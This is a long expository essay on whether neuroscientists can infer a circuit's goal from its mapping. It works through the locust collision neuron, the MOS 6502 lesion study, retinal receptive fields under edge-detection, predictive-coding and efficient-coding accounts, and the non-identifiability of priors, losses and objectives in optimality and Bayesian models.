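Locusts have a neuron, the lobula giant movement detector, that responds to objects on a collision course. Its firing rate peaks when the object fills a certain angle of the locust's view, and this typically triggers an escape. One group of inputs excites the neuron according to how fast the object's image is expanding, and another inhibits it according to the image's size. Fabrizio Gabbiani and his colleagues asked whether the neuron adds these two quantities or multiplies them, and found that sums could not fit the firing rates. They also found a mechanism for multiplication,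 in which the neuron's branches compress the excitatory input roughly logarithmically, the signals add where the branches meet, and the site where the neuron generates spikes approximately reverses the logarithm.

Fresco and colleagues regard this as a model for how to settle such disputes by studying what lies upstream and downstream of a circuit. The junction where the signals meet supports both addition and multiplication, but its surroundings use the multiplication. They admit that the same argument can be made about the surroundings, since calling the branches' activity a logarithm requires labelling the branches' own inputs. They think that in some cases we may only be able to say that a circuit computes one thing if its neighbours compute another.

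The locust is an easier case because the chain of labels ends outside the animal, in measurable angles and speeds. The evidence therefore supports a mapping from image size and speed to firing rate, which a scientist can accept without saying that the neuron is for escaping. The scientist still has to choose size and speed from the many properties of an approaching object, and an interest in collisions is a good reason to choose them.

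### The microprocessor

Gabbiani's group took more than twenty years to learn this much about one neuron. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, asked how much neuroscientists would understand if they had complete data. They treated a chip that engineers already understood, the MOS 6502, as if it were a brain. Versions of the chip ran the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and the Atari games console. Another team had photographed it under a microscope and mapped the connections among its 3,510 transistors accurately enough for a simulation to run the original games.

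The chip's "behaviours" were the video games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. Jonas and Kording simulated the first ten seconds after each game started, with no one playing, and could record the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire.

Neuroscientists often study a brain area by seeing what an animal can no longer do after that area is damaged. Jonas and Kording did the equivalent for each transistor in the chip, forcing it to stay on and checking whether the chip still drew the first frame of each game.

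| Effect of the damage | Transistors |
|---|---|
| No game affected | 1,565 |
| One game lost | 186 |
| Two games lost | 200 |
| All three games lost | 1,560 |

(These published counts add up to one more than the chip's total.) No transistor is specific to a game. Each helps to carry out some simple operation, such as adding two binary digits, and a game fails if it needs that operation early on. A researcher who knew nothing about computers might wrongly conclude that the 186 included "Donkey Kong transistors".

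Other methods gave equally plausible results. Some transistors switched at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, much as cells in the visual cortex respond to particular stimuli. However, the five examples Jonas and Kording show had no direct role in setting that brightness. Activity averaged over regions of the chip showed rhythms like those in brain recordings. A statistical test for influence between regions correctly found that the chip's registers, which hold numbers temporarily, affect its accumulator, which holds results, but for *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. A method that summarises all the activity in a few components picked up the chip's clock and the signal for switching between reading and writing memory.

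None of this amounted to the account that engineering students learn, in which the processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and sends numbers from its registers to an arithmetic unit. That unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording remark that they could have looked for adders if they had known the chip had them.

Jonas and Kording raise several objections to their own comparison between the brain and a chip. Neurons are noisier and far more varied than transistors and have many more inputs, and brains evolved, whereas a small team designed the chip. The three games were also poorly suited to isolating functions, because each uses many operations at once. Damage would have been easier to interpret if the chip had been repeating a single sum. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* adds that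 nobody knows what the brain's modules are, or whether it has the sort of hierarchy that makes a chip intelligible.

Jonas and Kording answer that most of the differences between the chip and a brain should make the chip easier to analyse, and that they see little reason to expect the same methods to do better on brains. Their argument is persuasive as a warning, since the methods produced results that looked meaningful but were not. It is weaker as evidence about any particular finding in neuroscience, which may rest on a better-designed experiment.

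The study also does not show that the data fit several incompatible accounts of the chip, only that a set of methods failed to extract an account from the data. The complete wiring was enough to reproduce the chip's behaviour, and someone familiar with binary arithmetic could have searched it for adders. But even a perfect list of adders and registers would not have shown whether a given chip's purpose was to run a home computer or a games console, because the same design was used in both.

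### Understanding as the ability to make changes

Jonas and Kording could check their results against a textbook, but there is no such textbook for the brain. Gurushankar and Grover (2021), in *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit*, propose a test that does not need one. They start from an idea of the biologist Yuri Lazebnik, that to understand a radio is to be able to fix it, and make it precise as follows:

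- A system is a network of nodes. At each step, every node updates a stored symbol using the symbols that reach it. An intervention changes what one node does at one moment.
- The investigator receives a full description of the network and a list of targets. Each target is a set of acceptable input–output mappings.
- The investigator must write a program of limited length that takes any target on the list and finds the smallest set of interventions that achieves it. If no set within an agreed size would work, the program must report this.

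The limit on the program's length stops the investigator from storing the result of every possible intervention. In one example, a network sends two messages to two receivers, and its middle link carries a combination of both messages. Changing the middle link alters what both receivers get, while changing an outer link alters what only one gets, so a very short program can pass the test.

Gurushankar and Grover also prove that no general method can pass this test for every network. Such a method could tell us whether a network already meets a target, because the network would then need zero interventions. Rice's theorem, from computer science, rules out any procedure that answers questions of this kind for all programs. But the proof requires nodes that can store infinitely many symbols, so it does not cover a network whose nodes store finitely many, such as the MOS 6502, and it may not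 cover a brain.

van Bree (2023), in *A Critical Perspective on Neural Mechanisms in Cognitive Neuroscience*, likewise recommends testing whether a scientist can intervene on a circuit's parts to get one output instead of another. These are demanding tests of how well someone understands a mechanism, but the person running the test has to choose the output. Gurushankar and Grover illustrate their targets with the brain's reward network, where one set of mappings might correspond to addiction and another to healthy motivation. The investigator receives these sets along with the description of the network, and does not have to work out from the network which of them is healthy.

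### How Marr and Poggio changed their algorithm

Evidence about how a system works can still overturn a theory, as Marr and Poggio found with stereo vision. Their 1976 algorithm used a network with one cell for each possible pairing of points, so the example with four dots in each eye would need 16 cells. Cells that paired the same dot with different partners inhibited each other, which enforced uniqueness. Neighbouring cells that represented the same disparity excited each other, which favoured continuity. For instance, the cell pairing L2 with R2 would excite the one pairing L1 with R1, while the cell pairing L1 with R2 would inhibit it. The network updated its cells repeatedly until they settled into a solution.

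The 1976 algorithm worked on computer-generated patterns of random dots, but psychophysical experiments, which test how perception depends on stimuli, suggested that people use a different method. People appear to match coarse and fine detail through partly separate channels, so noise in one need not prevent a match in the other. They can also tolerate some blurring or enlargement of one eye's image, and they move their eyes to fuse points with large disparities. The algorithm worked at a single scale and did not use eye movements.

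The algorithm that Marr and Poggio published in 1979 filters each image at several scales and marks the places where brightness changes sharply. It matches the coarse marks first, since these are far apart and have few false targets nearby. The coarse matches then guide the eyes until the finer marks are close enough to match, and a memory stores the results.

The algorithms predict different successes and failures, so psychophysical experiments could distinguish between them. Experiments could also have counted against the claim that people match points at all, if people had been unable to see depth in random-dot patterns, where one eye's image alone gives no clue to depth. But Marr and Poggio took the results as evidence about how people match points, and still assumed that matching was the task.

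## One receptive field and several proposed goals

Scientists who agree on a circuit's mapping may still disagree about its purpose, as with the machine that could add up either prices or parcel weights. The retina is a good test of whether facts about the circuit can settle such a disagreement, because physiologists have measured its output closely and theorists have explained that output in several ways.

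### The retina's output cells

Photoreceptors in the retina turn light into electrical signals. Other cells process these signals, and ganglion cells send the results down the optic nerve. A ganglion cell responds to light only on a small patch of the retina, called its receptive field. *Could information theory provide an ecological theory of sensory processing?* (Atick, 1992) describes a typical cell's firing rate as close to a weighted sum of the receptor signals from that patch. In an on-centre cell the weights are positive in the middle and negative in the surrounding ring, so a small bright spot excites the cell while even illumination has little effect. Off-centre cells have the opposite arrangement.

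Marr wrote in a later chapter of *Vision*, *In Defense of the Approach*, that one class of these cells signals ∇²G ∗ I. I is the image, G is a blur, ∇² is a second derivative, and the asterisk means that the calculation is repeated across the whole image. Brightness changes fastest at an edge, so its first derivative peaks there and its second derivative passes through zero. Marr called such points zero-crossings and thought the visual system used them to mark edges.

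A one-dimensional example needs only three weights: 2 for the centre and −1 for each neighbour. (This is a second derivative with its sign reversed and no blur.) Suppose that a row of six points has brightness 10, 10, 10, 20, 20, 20. The filter gives these results at the four inner points:

| | Point 2 | Point 3 | Point 4 | Point 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Filter output | 0 | −10 | 10 | 0 |
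| Average of the two neighbours | 10 | 15 | 15 | 20 |
| Brightness minus that average | 0 | −5 | 5 | 0 |

On Marr's reading, the output is an edge signal. It changes sign between points 3 and 4, where dark meets light, and is zero where the brightness is even.

The last two rows of the table suggest another reading. If we predict each point's brightness by averaging its neighbours, the filter output is twice the error, because 2b − a − c = 2[b − (a + c)/2]. Srinivasan, Laughlin and Dubs proposed in 1982 that the retina works roughly this way, a scheme now known as predictive coding. Druckmann, Hu and Chklovskii explain that many receptors have to share far fewer output neurons, so it helps to subtract whatever can be predicted from nearby receptors.

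A third proposal comes from information theory. Barlow, who had called the frog's cells bug detectors, suggested in 1961 that sensory systems recode their input to remove redundancy without losing information. Neuroscientists call this efficient coding. Atick measures redundancy as follows:

redundancy = 1 − information carried / capacity used

For example, if four symbols occur with probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛ and ⅛, they carry 1.75 bits each on average, so a code that uses two binary digits for every symbol has a redundancy of 12.5 per cent. Images are redundant mainly because neighbouring points tend to have similar brightness. In *What Does the Retina Know About Natural Scenes?*, Atick and Redlich (1992) argued that the "retinal goal" is to make the outputs as statistically independent of one another as possible, within limits set by noise.

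### Where the proposals part company

Prediction and redundancy removal can require different filters. Suppose brightness along a row rises or falls by an independent random amount from each point to the next. The filter with weights −1, 2, −1 then gives the change into a point minus the change out of it. The output at the next point contains that second change again with a plus sign, so neighbouring outputs have a correlation of −½. A simpler filter that subtracts each point from the next gives only one of these independent changes at a time, so its outputs are uncorrelated. In the example above, its output at the edge would be a single 10 instead of the pair −10 and 10.

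In natural scenes, the strength of a pattern of light and dark stripes roughly halves when its spatial frequency, the number of stripes per degree of view, doubles. A filter that gives all frequencies equal strength, which engineers call whitening, therefore has to double its amplification whenever the frequency doubles. The −1, 2, −1 filter roughly quadruples it for coarse patterns. Atick compared the whitening filter with measurements made in bright light and found that the two rose at the same rate for coarse patterns.

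This counts against an exact second derivative, but only weakly against edge finding as the goal. The output of any symmetrical filter whose weights sum to zero changes sign at a straight edge, so a theorist who thinks the retina is for finding edges can accept the measured filter without giving up that view.

Dim light is a harder test because the random arrival of photons makes the noise large compared with the signal. If two neighbouring receptors have signals with variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, the sum and difference of those signals, each divided by √2, are uncorrelated and have variances of 1.9 and 0.1. Whitening would amplify the difference until it was as strong as the sum.

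- In bright light, suppose each receptor adds noise with a variance of 0.01. The difference contains ten times as much signal as noise, so amplifying it is worthwhile.
- In dim light, suppose the noise variance is 1. The difference now contains ten times as much noise as signal, while the sum still contains more signal than noise. The retina would do better to add neighbouring signals together than to subtract them.

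So a retina that removes redundancy but also avoids passing on noise should lose its inhibitory surround as the light fades. Turner, Sanchez Giraldo and colleagues state this prediction in similar terms in *Stimulus- and goal-oriented frameworks for understanding natural vision*. Predictive coding also implies it, because a neighbouring receptor's signal is less useful for prediction when it is noisy. In the two-receptor example, the best prediction multiplies the neighbour's signal by 0.89 in bright light but only by 0.45 in dim light.

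Measurements in cats and macaques agree with the prediction. In bright light, the animals' retinal filters respond best to patterns of intermediate fineness. As the light dims, the filters increasingly pass coarse patterns too, until they mostly blur the image. Cells early in a fly's visual pathway change in the same way.

These results rule out the claim that ganglion cells mark edges with zero-crossings at every light level. If the surround disappears and the weights become ¼, ½, ¼, the row in the example gives 10, 12.5, 17.5 and 20, which are all positive, so there is no zero-crossing. But a later stage could still find the edge by subtracting neighbouring values, since the largest difference, 5, lies between points 3 and 4. In dim light, the retina might therefore still be preparing an image for edge finding, even though it no longer marks the edges itself.

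The measurements also rule out the simplest version of efficient coding. Atick accepts that removing correlations cannot be the retina's only goal when there is noise, so he adds a stage that filters noise out first. He admits it is unclear what principle governs this stage in a real retina. The revised theory matches how human contrast sensitivity changes over a wide range of light levels, and he calls the match a prediction without free parameters. That is true of the effect of light level, but he first had to fix several constants, such as the amount of noise. The theory matches single cells only qualitatively. Atick says this is because it describes the whole population of cells and treats them all as identical.

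Turner and colleagues raise a different difficulty. Our eyes make tiny movements even when we look steadily at something, and these movements flatten the spectrum of coarse patterns before any neuron responds, which would leave the surround less redundancy to remove. The large, rapid movements that shift our gaze do not have this effect, so Turner and colleagues discuss the possibility that a cell relies on its surround just after a shift and on the small movements later. Further experiments could test this, but someone who thinks the surround exists to remove redundancy has to say when it does so.

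### What a good fit can establish

Experiments can eliminate a stated goal if it implies a definite prediction and the circuit does something else. One example involves cells in the mouse retina that respond to motion in a particular direction. Physiologists had long sorted them into four types, which prefer motion up, down, left and right. These directions match the pull of four of the muscles that turn the eye, and the cells send signals to a region involved in eye movements, so they seemed to help control those muscles. Turner and colleagues describe how Sabbah and colleagues then mapped the cells across the whole retina. Away from the centre, the preferred directions were not at right angles, and they fitted the patterns of motion a mouse sees as it moves forwards, backwards, up or down.

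A good fit is harder to interpret than a bad one. In 1981, Simon Laughlin found one of the best fits in cells of the blowfly's eye that respond to contrast. Such a cell has a limited number of distinguishable responses, and it transmits the most information when it uses them equally often. If it had ten responses, each should cover a tenth of the contrasts the fly encounters. Laughlin measured contrasts in dry woodland and lakeside vegetation, calculated the ideal response curve and found that the cells followed it closely. He measured the scenery separately from the cells, so his method did not guarantee the agreement.

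Laughlin's result is strong evidence that the cell's responses suit the contrasts in the fly's surroundings, but it does not show what the fly uses contrast for. Information in the technical sense depends only on how improbable a message is and, as Atick emphasises, not on what the message means. An unusual pattern of leaves can carry as many bits as an approaching wasp. Efficient coding therefore describes how to use a limited capacity, but not which messages are worth sending.

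Atick's account of colour vision shows a further complication, which is that a single goal can permit several mappings. The retina's "red" and "green" receptors respond to overlapping ranges of wavelengths, so their signals are correlated. In goldfish the two sensitivities peak about 90 nanometres apart, compared with about 30 in macaques. Atick put a small overlap into his theory for the fish and a large one for the monkey, and got two different kinds of cell:

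- In the fish, cells compare red with green at every point of their receptive fields.
- In the monkey, cells mostly take one colour from the centre and subtract the other in the surround.

Physiologists had found both kinds, so the theory explains a difference between species that a general appeal to edges would not. But removing correlations was not enough to produce the monkey's cells. If two signals are uncorrelated and equally strong, any rotation of them gives two new mixtures that are also uncorrelated. Atick chose a mixture by adding the requirement that no nerve fibre should carry mostly noise. This is sensible for an optic nerve, but it is another assumption about what the retina should achieve. He also had to assume how strongly red and green are correlated in natural scenes, because few measurements existed.

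The retina raises the general problem of how far we can infer a system's goal from how well the system achieves it, which also arises for behaviour. The match between theory and measurement in the retina supports efficient coding only to the extent that we would expect different measurements under rival goals.

### Simple cells and shading

The rival proposals are easier to compare in the visual cortex, where theorists have derived nearly the same receptive fields from very different goals. Hubel and Wiesel had found what they called simple cells, whose receptive fields have excitatory and inhibitory strips side by side. A simple cell responds strongly to a bar or an edge at one position and angle, and many scientists called it a bar or edge detector.

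Marr disliked this habit. People had also called centre-surround cells blob detectors, although such cells also respond to lines, edges and pairs of blobs. The small filter in the earlier example is likewise ambiguous. It outputs 10 both at the edge formed by 10, 20, 20 and at the faint spot formed by 10, 15, 10, so we can't tell from the output alone which was there. Marr thought it "criminal, intellectually" to treat simple cells both as filters of this kind and as detectors of features. He thought simple cells detect zero-crossings.

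Lehky and Sejnowski (1988), in *Network model of shape-from-shading*, found that the cells supposed to detect bars and edges might be useful for working out how a surface curves from the gradual shading in its image. They trained an artificial neural network to do this task, and units inside it had receptive fields similar to those of the cells. Nobody had previously connected such receptive fields with shading.

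We know what these units contribute to because Lehky and Sejnowski chose the network's task. Their result shows that the receptive fields of simple cells in the cortex are compatible with recovering curvature, but not that the cells do recover it. It also reveals a weakness in arguments by elimination. A scientist in 1987 who had ruled out every known alternative to edge detection would not have considered curvature, and so might have been wrong to conclude that the goal was edge detection.

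Lehky and Sejnowski recommended looking at a cell's "projective field", the connections it makes with later stages, as well as its receptive field. This is useful because two cells with the same inputs can affect different parts of a network. In their model, the connections lead to output units whose activity we interpret as curvature because training compared it with the correct curvatures, but the cortex has no list of correct answers for a physiologist to inspect.

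In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field obtained similar receptive fields without setting any visual task. They looked for a collection of patterns that could reproduce small patches of natural photographs when added together in the right amounts, with as few patterns as possible in use at a time. This approach, called sparse coding, minimises a cost of the form

cost = Σ (image − Σ aᵢφᵢ)² + λ Σ S(aᵢ)

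where φᵢ is one of the patterns, aᵢ is the amount of it used, S is a penalty for using it, and λ sets how much the penalty matters. The first term adds up the squared errors over all points in the patch. To see why edges help, take the row 10, 10, 10, 20, 20, 20 again. It is equal to

15 × (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) + 5 × (−1, −1, −1, 1, 1, 1)

so two numbers replace six, provided that the collection includes an edge-shaped pattern. When Olshausen and Field minimised the cost over many patches, most of the patterns became small, oriented strips of light and dark, much like the receptive fields of simple cells.

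One project aimed to recover curvature and the other to describe images economically, yet both led to oriented receptive fields. Finding such fields in the cortex therefore gives little reason to favor either of these goals or edge detection over the others. More detailed recordings can provide better evidence. Turner and colleagues report that a stricter version of sparse coding, which allows only a limited number of neurons to be active, better matches the variety of receptive fields in macaques. They also describe work by Wilson Geisler and others on filters suited to particular tasks. Filters for picking out the foreground of a scene ran either parallel or perpendicular to surface boundaries, while filters for identifying patches of an image had a wider spread of orientations and looked more like those of the visual cortex.

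So recordings can make some goals less plausible than others, but the comparison includes only goals worked out in enough detail to test. Scientists have since made similar comparisons with much larger trained networks.

### Serving several goals at once

Perhaps there is no need to choose a single goal for the receptive field. Turner and colleagues point out that inhibition between neighbouring cells can both remove redundancy and make edges easier to find. In lecture slides, Meister (2004) wrote a ganglion cell's response as the centre minus half the sum of its neighbours, and listed two benefits: suppressing predictable patterns and enhancing novel features such as edges.

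This reply removes much of the conflict. The claims that the retina helps to find edges and that it saves capacity in the optic nerve are compatible, so evidence for one is not evidence against the other. They conflict only when someone calls one goal the main one, as Atick does with building an efficient representation. The natural way to test such a claim is to find conditions in which the goals conflict and see which one the circuit serves better. The goals don't conflict in dim light, because blurring away the noise helps with both finding edges and saving capacity.

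Different cells in the retina may also have different goals, which a theory that gives the retina a single goal would have to ignore. Turner and colleagues suggest that cells that send signals to many later stages do the general-purpose processing that efficient coding describes, while other cells serve particular behaviours. Direction-selective cells often provide good information about motion at the expense of other features, which would be odd if every cell's goal were to transmit as much information as possible. Other ganglion cells help set the body's daily rhythm.

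But a list of goals can easily become too long, because a circuit can have useful effects that do not explain why it exists. Edges are places where brightness is hard to predict from its surroundings, so a circuit that existed only to save capacity would tend to highlight them anyway. Finding edges would then be a by-product. Saving capacity could instead be a by-product of finding edges. A recording of the ganglion cells shows both effects in either case, so the output alone gives no reason to count one as a purpose and exclude the other.

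Marr wrote that what counts as a reasonable description of the retina "depends on your point of view". He accepted ∇²G as an adequate description because he was interested in information processing. A physiologist would also want to know how the retina computes it, and a chemist studying light receptors might find the formula irrelevant. They are interested in different levels of explanation, so they can all be right. The remark is less helpful for choosing between edge finding and efficient coding, since supporters of both share Marr's interest in information processing.

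Marr printed his formula beside a picture of the retina and the circuit diagram of a silicon chip that Graham Nudd of the Hughes Research Laboratories had built for Marr's group. The chip could filter images at the speed of television. Marr wrote that the formula, the retina and the chip were similar at the most general level of description "of their function". They share a mapping, at least roughly, but as with the MOS 6502, the circuit diagram does not show what a particular chip is for.

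## Goals, beliefs and limits in optimality models

Efficient coding belongs to a large family of theories that explain a system by showing that it performs some task about as well as it could. Levenstein, Alvarez and colleagues call these normative models in *On the role of theory and modeling in neuroscience* (2020). In their account, the theorist writes down the goal as an objective, states the constraints on the system, and assumes that the system does as well on the objective as the constraints allow. The theorist can then calculate what the system should do.

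A normative model presents a computation as the best one, so its goal cannot be left vague. Marr's standard was less strict, since he asked a theorist to show that a computation was appropriate. *Optimization and simplicity* (Gilman, 1996) suggests that Marr's own theory of vision is not purely an optimising theory.

### Rational analysis and the cost of thinking

The psychologist John Anderson turned this idea into a method for studying the mind in 1990 and called it rational analysis. As he explained in *Is human cognition adaptive?* (1991), its predictions come from the statistics of the environment and not from assumptions about how the mind is built. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, list his six steps:

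1. Specify precisely the goals of the cognitive system.
2. Make a formal model of the environment to which the system is adapted.
3. Assume as little as possible about the system's computational limits.
4. Derive the best behaviour, given the first three steps.
5. Compare this behaviour with published experiments.
6. If the predictions are wrong, go round again.

In their work on forgetting, for example, Anderson and Lael Schooler assumed that memory has the goal of keeping ready whatever a person is most likely to need. They studied the environment through sources such as newspaper headlines, and found that the longer a word had been absent, the less likely it was to appear the next day. People's recall declines with time in a similar way, as expected if memory has that goal.

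The theorist specifies the goal at step 1 and doesn't test it separately at any later step. If the predictions fail, the theorist goes back at step 6, but the failure doesn't show whether the mistake was in the goal, the environment or the limits. If the predictions succeed, the theorist has evidence for all three assumptions taken together.

Lieder and Griffiths think that Anderson's third step is often unrealistic, because finding exact answers to many everyday problems would take any brain too long. Their own method, resource-rational analysis, also accounts for the resources that thinking uses. It starts with a computational-level description of a problem and its solution. The theorist then proposes which operations the mind has available and what resources they use, finds the procedure that best balances results against resource use, and tests its predictions. If the predictions are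 wrong, the theorist revises either the problem or the limits and repeats the process. *Rational use of cognitive resources* (2014), an earlier account of the method, places such models between Marr's computational and algorithmic levels.

In simplified form, the best procedure is the one with the largest value of

average value of the result − average cost of running the procedure

among all the procedures that the brain can run. The cost is what a person gives up by not spending the same time and effort on something else.

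Suppose a shopper can judge whether a melon is ripe in two ways. A glance takes one second and is right 80 per cent of the time, while pressing and smelling the melon takes four seconds and is right 95 per cent of the time. If a correct judgment is worth V and each second costs λ, the glance is worth 0.8V − λ and the careful test is worth 0.95V − 4λ. The careful test is better only if V is more than 20 times λ. A shopper who just glances may care little about melons or be in a hurry, since the choice depends only on the ratio of V to λ. The shopper may also never have learned to judge a melon by its smell, in which case we can't infer even the ratio from the choice.

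### Every mapping is the best at something

The same difficulty affects normative models in general. Let f be the mapping that a scientist has observed, J an objective that gives every mapping a score, and C the set of mappings that the limits allow. A normative model explains f by claiming that

f has the highest J of all the mappings in C

At best the scientist knows f, and has to supply J and C. Two choices always work:

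- Let J give a score of 1 to f and 0 to every other mapping. The objective is then "behave as f does", and nothing can beat f at that.
- Let C contain only f. Then f is the best available mapping under any objective, even one that rewards doing the job badly.

The cash register that no longer carries digits can be called optimal in two ways. It adds without carrying perfectly, and if we treat its worn part as a fixed limit, no register with that limit could do better at billing customers. Nobody would accept either claim as a reason not to repair it. So the fact that some objective J and limits C make a system optimal is no evidence about its goal. A normative model provides such evidence only if the theorist had other reasons for choosing its objective and limits.

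Even when an objective and a limit are both sensible, either can explain the same choice. The foraging animal described earlier could take trip A, B or C, which offered 6, 10 and 14 units of food at travel costs of 1, 4 and 9. If it takes trip B, it might be maximising food minus travel cost, with no limit on how far it can go, or it might be maximising food alone but be unable to manage a trip that costs more than 5. A new trip that offers 20 units of food at a cost of 12 would separate these hypotheses, because only an animal that maximises the difference would take it, for a net gain of 8. But if the animal refuses, a theorist can still explain its choice without a limit by supposing that long journeys are disproportionately tiring. If the true cost is a quarter of the square of the stated travel cost, trips A, B and C and the new one are worth 5.75, 6, −6.25 and −16, so B is still the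 best.

David Redish and colleagues encountered this problem with real rodents. Levenstein and colleagues, who include Redish, report that the animals failed to maximise their reward because they stayed too long at feeding sites and accepted offers that required too long a wait. Redish's group could make the behaviour optimal again by adding a hidden penalty to the objective. Further experiments, including neural recordings, then suggested that this penalty works like regret at leaving an option behind. These experiments are the more persuasive evidence, since a theorist can nearly always find some penalty that makes behaviour optimal, but the recordings might have shown no sign of one.

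A theorist can also conclude that a system is not optimal. In mammals the photoreceptors lie behind the retina's other cells, so the nerve fibres must pass through the retina to reach the brain, which creates a blind spot that octopuses don't have. Levenstein and colleagues call the mammalian eye suboptimal, but they also mention that genetic search limits what evolution can find. Another theorist could count those limits as part of C and call our eyes the best available. The more of an animal's history a theorist counts as a limit, the fewer alternatives remain in C, and the less it means to call the result optimal.

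### Trading beliefs for losses

Many normative models in psychology concern decisions under uncertainty, and these allow the theorist to trade beliefs for goals as well. They use Bayesian decision theory, which has three ingredients:

- The prior, p(s), is the probability of each possible state of the world, s, before the evidence comes in.
- The likelihood, p(x | s), is the probability of observing x if the world is in state s.
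- The loss, L(s, a), is the cost of taking action a in state s.

After observing x, the best action is the one with the smallest value of

Σ p(s) × p(x | s) × L(s, a)

where the sum is over all the states.

The prior and the loss affect the choice only through their product. Suppose we pick a positive weight for each state, multiply that state's prior by the weight, and divide its losses by the same weight. The weights cancel, so the best action is the same for every possible observation. (The new priors may not add up to 1, but dividing them all by their total does not affect which action is best.)

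For example, suppose an animal hears a rustle in the grass and has to decide whether to flee. Danger has a probability of 0.2. Staying put when there is danger, a miss, costs 4, and fleeing when there is none, a false alarm, costs 1. Correct decisions cost nothing. The animal should flee if

0.2 × p(x | danger) × 4 > 0.8 × p(x | safety) × 1

Dividing both sides by 0.8 shows that it should flee whenever the rustle is more probable in danger than in safety, that is, when the likelihood ratio p(x | danger) / p(x | safety) exceeds 1.

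Now suppose another animal considers danger and safety equally likely, and a miss costs it no more than a false alarm. It should flee if

0.5 × p(x | danger) × 1 > 0.5 × p(x | safety) × 1

which is the same rule. Weights of 2.5 for danger and 0.625 for safety turn the first animal's priors into 0.5 and 0.5 and its losses into 1.6 and 1.6. Many other combinations also give this rule:

| Probability of danger | Cost of a miss | Cost of a false alarm | Flee if the likelihood ratio exceeds |
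|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose one animal, the optimist, puts the probability of danger at 0.2, and another, the pessimist, puts it at 0.5. Both hear a rustle that is three times as probable in danger as in safety, which raises the optimist's probability of danger to about 0.43 and the pessimist's to 0.75. Both run, the optimist because being caught would be so much worse than a wasted sprint, and the pessimist because danger is the more likely explanation. An observer with a complete record of what each animal heard and did could not tell which was the optimist.

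Some new experiments would also fail to distinguish the two animals. If either the cost of a miss or the odds of danger doubles, both animals will flee at any likelihood ratio above ½. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to fix the prior or the loss at a known value. For instance, if danger is present on exactly half of all occasions and both animals learn this, the optimist will flee at any ratio above ¼, while the pessimist will still flee only above 1.

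Decision theorists have long known about this problem. In 1954 Leonard Savage proved that the choices of a sufficiently consistent person determine a unique set of probabilities. But his proof assumes that each outcome is worth the same to that person in every state of the world, which is false of things like umbrellas, which are worth more when it rains.

### Fitting the model after the fact

As Bayesian models spread through psychology, some psychologists complained that the models could explain anything. In 2011 Matt Jones and Bradley Love criticised what they called Bayesian Fundamentalism, the practice of developing theories from the problem and the environment with little regard for the mechanisms in the head. They also noted that modellers rarely compare Bayesian models that make different assumptions. In *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, Bowers and Davis (2012)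 then collected cases in which, they argued, modellers had chosen their assumptions to suit the data.

Objects seem to move more slowly when contrast is low, which may be why drivers speed up in fog. In 2002 Yair Weiss and colleagues explained the illusion by proposing that people have a prior expectation that things move slowly, and rely on it more when they cannot see well. Suppose that this prior is a bell curve centred on zero with a variance of 9, and that a driver's eyes indicate 10 metres a second. If the error in this signal has a variance of 1 in clear air, the best estimate is 10 × 9/(9 + 1), or 9 metres a second. If fog raises the error's variance to 9, the best estimate falls to 5 metres a second.

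Weiss and colleagues admitted that they had no direct evidence for this prior. Other researchers later found that low contrast can make fast objects seem faster. Alan Stocker and Eero Simoncelli replied that if their own data had shown such an effect, the model could have fitted it with a prior that rises again at high speeds.

Another case concerns the objective. Goalkeepers save the most penalties when they wait to see where the ball is going, yet the vast majority of the time they jump before they know. Michael Bar-Eli and colleagues argued in 2009 that jumping early is optimal because goalkeepers want to avoid the feeling of having conceded a goal while standing still, as well as to prevent goals. Bowers and Davis find this plausible but point out that if the goalkeepers had waited, that would have counted as optimal under the same theory, with preventing goals as the objective.

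The third case is a reasoning test by Peter Wason. People see four cards that show A, K, 2 and 7, and choose which to turn over to test the rule that a card with an A on one side has a 2 on the other. The right choices are A and 7, because only a card that has an A and a number other than 2 would break the rule, but people often choose A and 2. Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater showed in 1994 that A and 2 are the most informative choices if As and 2s are rare. However, to fit the results of 65 experiments in which people judged whether conclusions followed from similar rules, their model had to treat the things mentioned in the rules as fairly common. Oaksford and Chater answered that people take the rule as a conjecture in Wason's test and as an assertion in the other experiments, and so make different assumptions about rarity.

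These explanations may still be true, and goalkeepers may well dread looking idle. But a theorist who can choose the prior or the objective after seeing the results will nearly always find one that fits, so the fit gives little reason to believe the explanation. Bowers and Davis conclude that such models describe behaviour without showing that it is rational. *Post hoc rationalism in science*, a commentary on Jones and Love, treats Bayesian models as one example of a wider habit of calling human judgments optimal after seeing the data.

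In *The imaginary fundamentalists*, Chater, Goodman and colleagues (2011) denied that Bayesian Fundamentalism exists and said that Bayesian researchers rigorously compare multiple models. In *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012) replied more fully to Bowers and Davis. They wrote that Bayesian models usually aim to explain behaviour, not to show that people are optimal. "Optimal" has no meaning until someone specifies the problem, so a Bayesian model's content is its claims about the problem people are solving. They also distinguished a framework, which is too general to refute directly, as the germ theory of disease is, from the particular models that scientists build with it. They argued that rival frameworks have just as much freedom, but that it is less obvious. For instance, many neural network models of reading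 use the logarithm of a word's frequency simply because it fits the data.

Griffiths and colleagues are right that Bayesian models are not the only flexible ones, and Bowers and Davis said they had never claimed otherwise. But if a model is a claim about which problem people are solving, its success should be evidence for that problem over others. Bowers and Davis replied in *Is That What Bayesians Believe?* (2012) that different priors and likelihoods would quite likely fit the data just as well. They could have made a stronger claim about priors and losses, because the weights guarantee that an equally good alternative exists.

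### What the remedies assume

The dispute suggests some remedies, each of which restricts the theorist's choices and needs its own assumption. The most direct is to measure the prior separately. Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum did this in 2006 when they asked students to predict, for example, how long a man aged 18, 39, 61, 83 or 96 would live. They took the prior from the actual distribution of life spans, calculated the best prediction for each age, and found that the students' predictions were often close to it.

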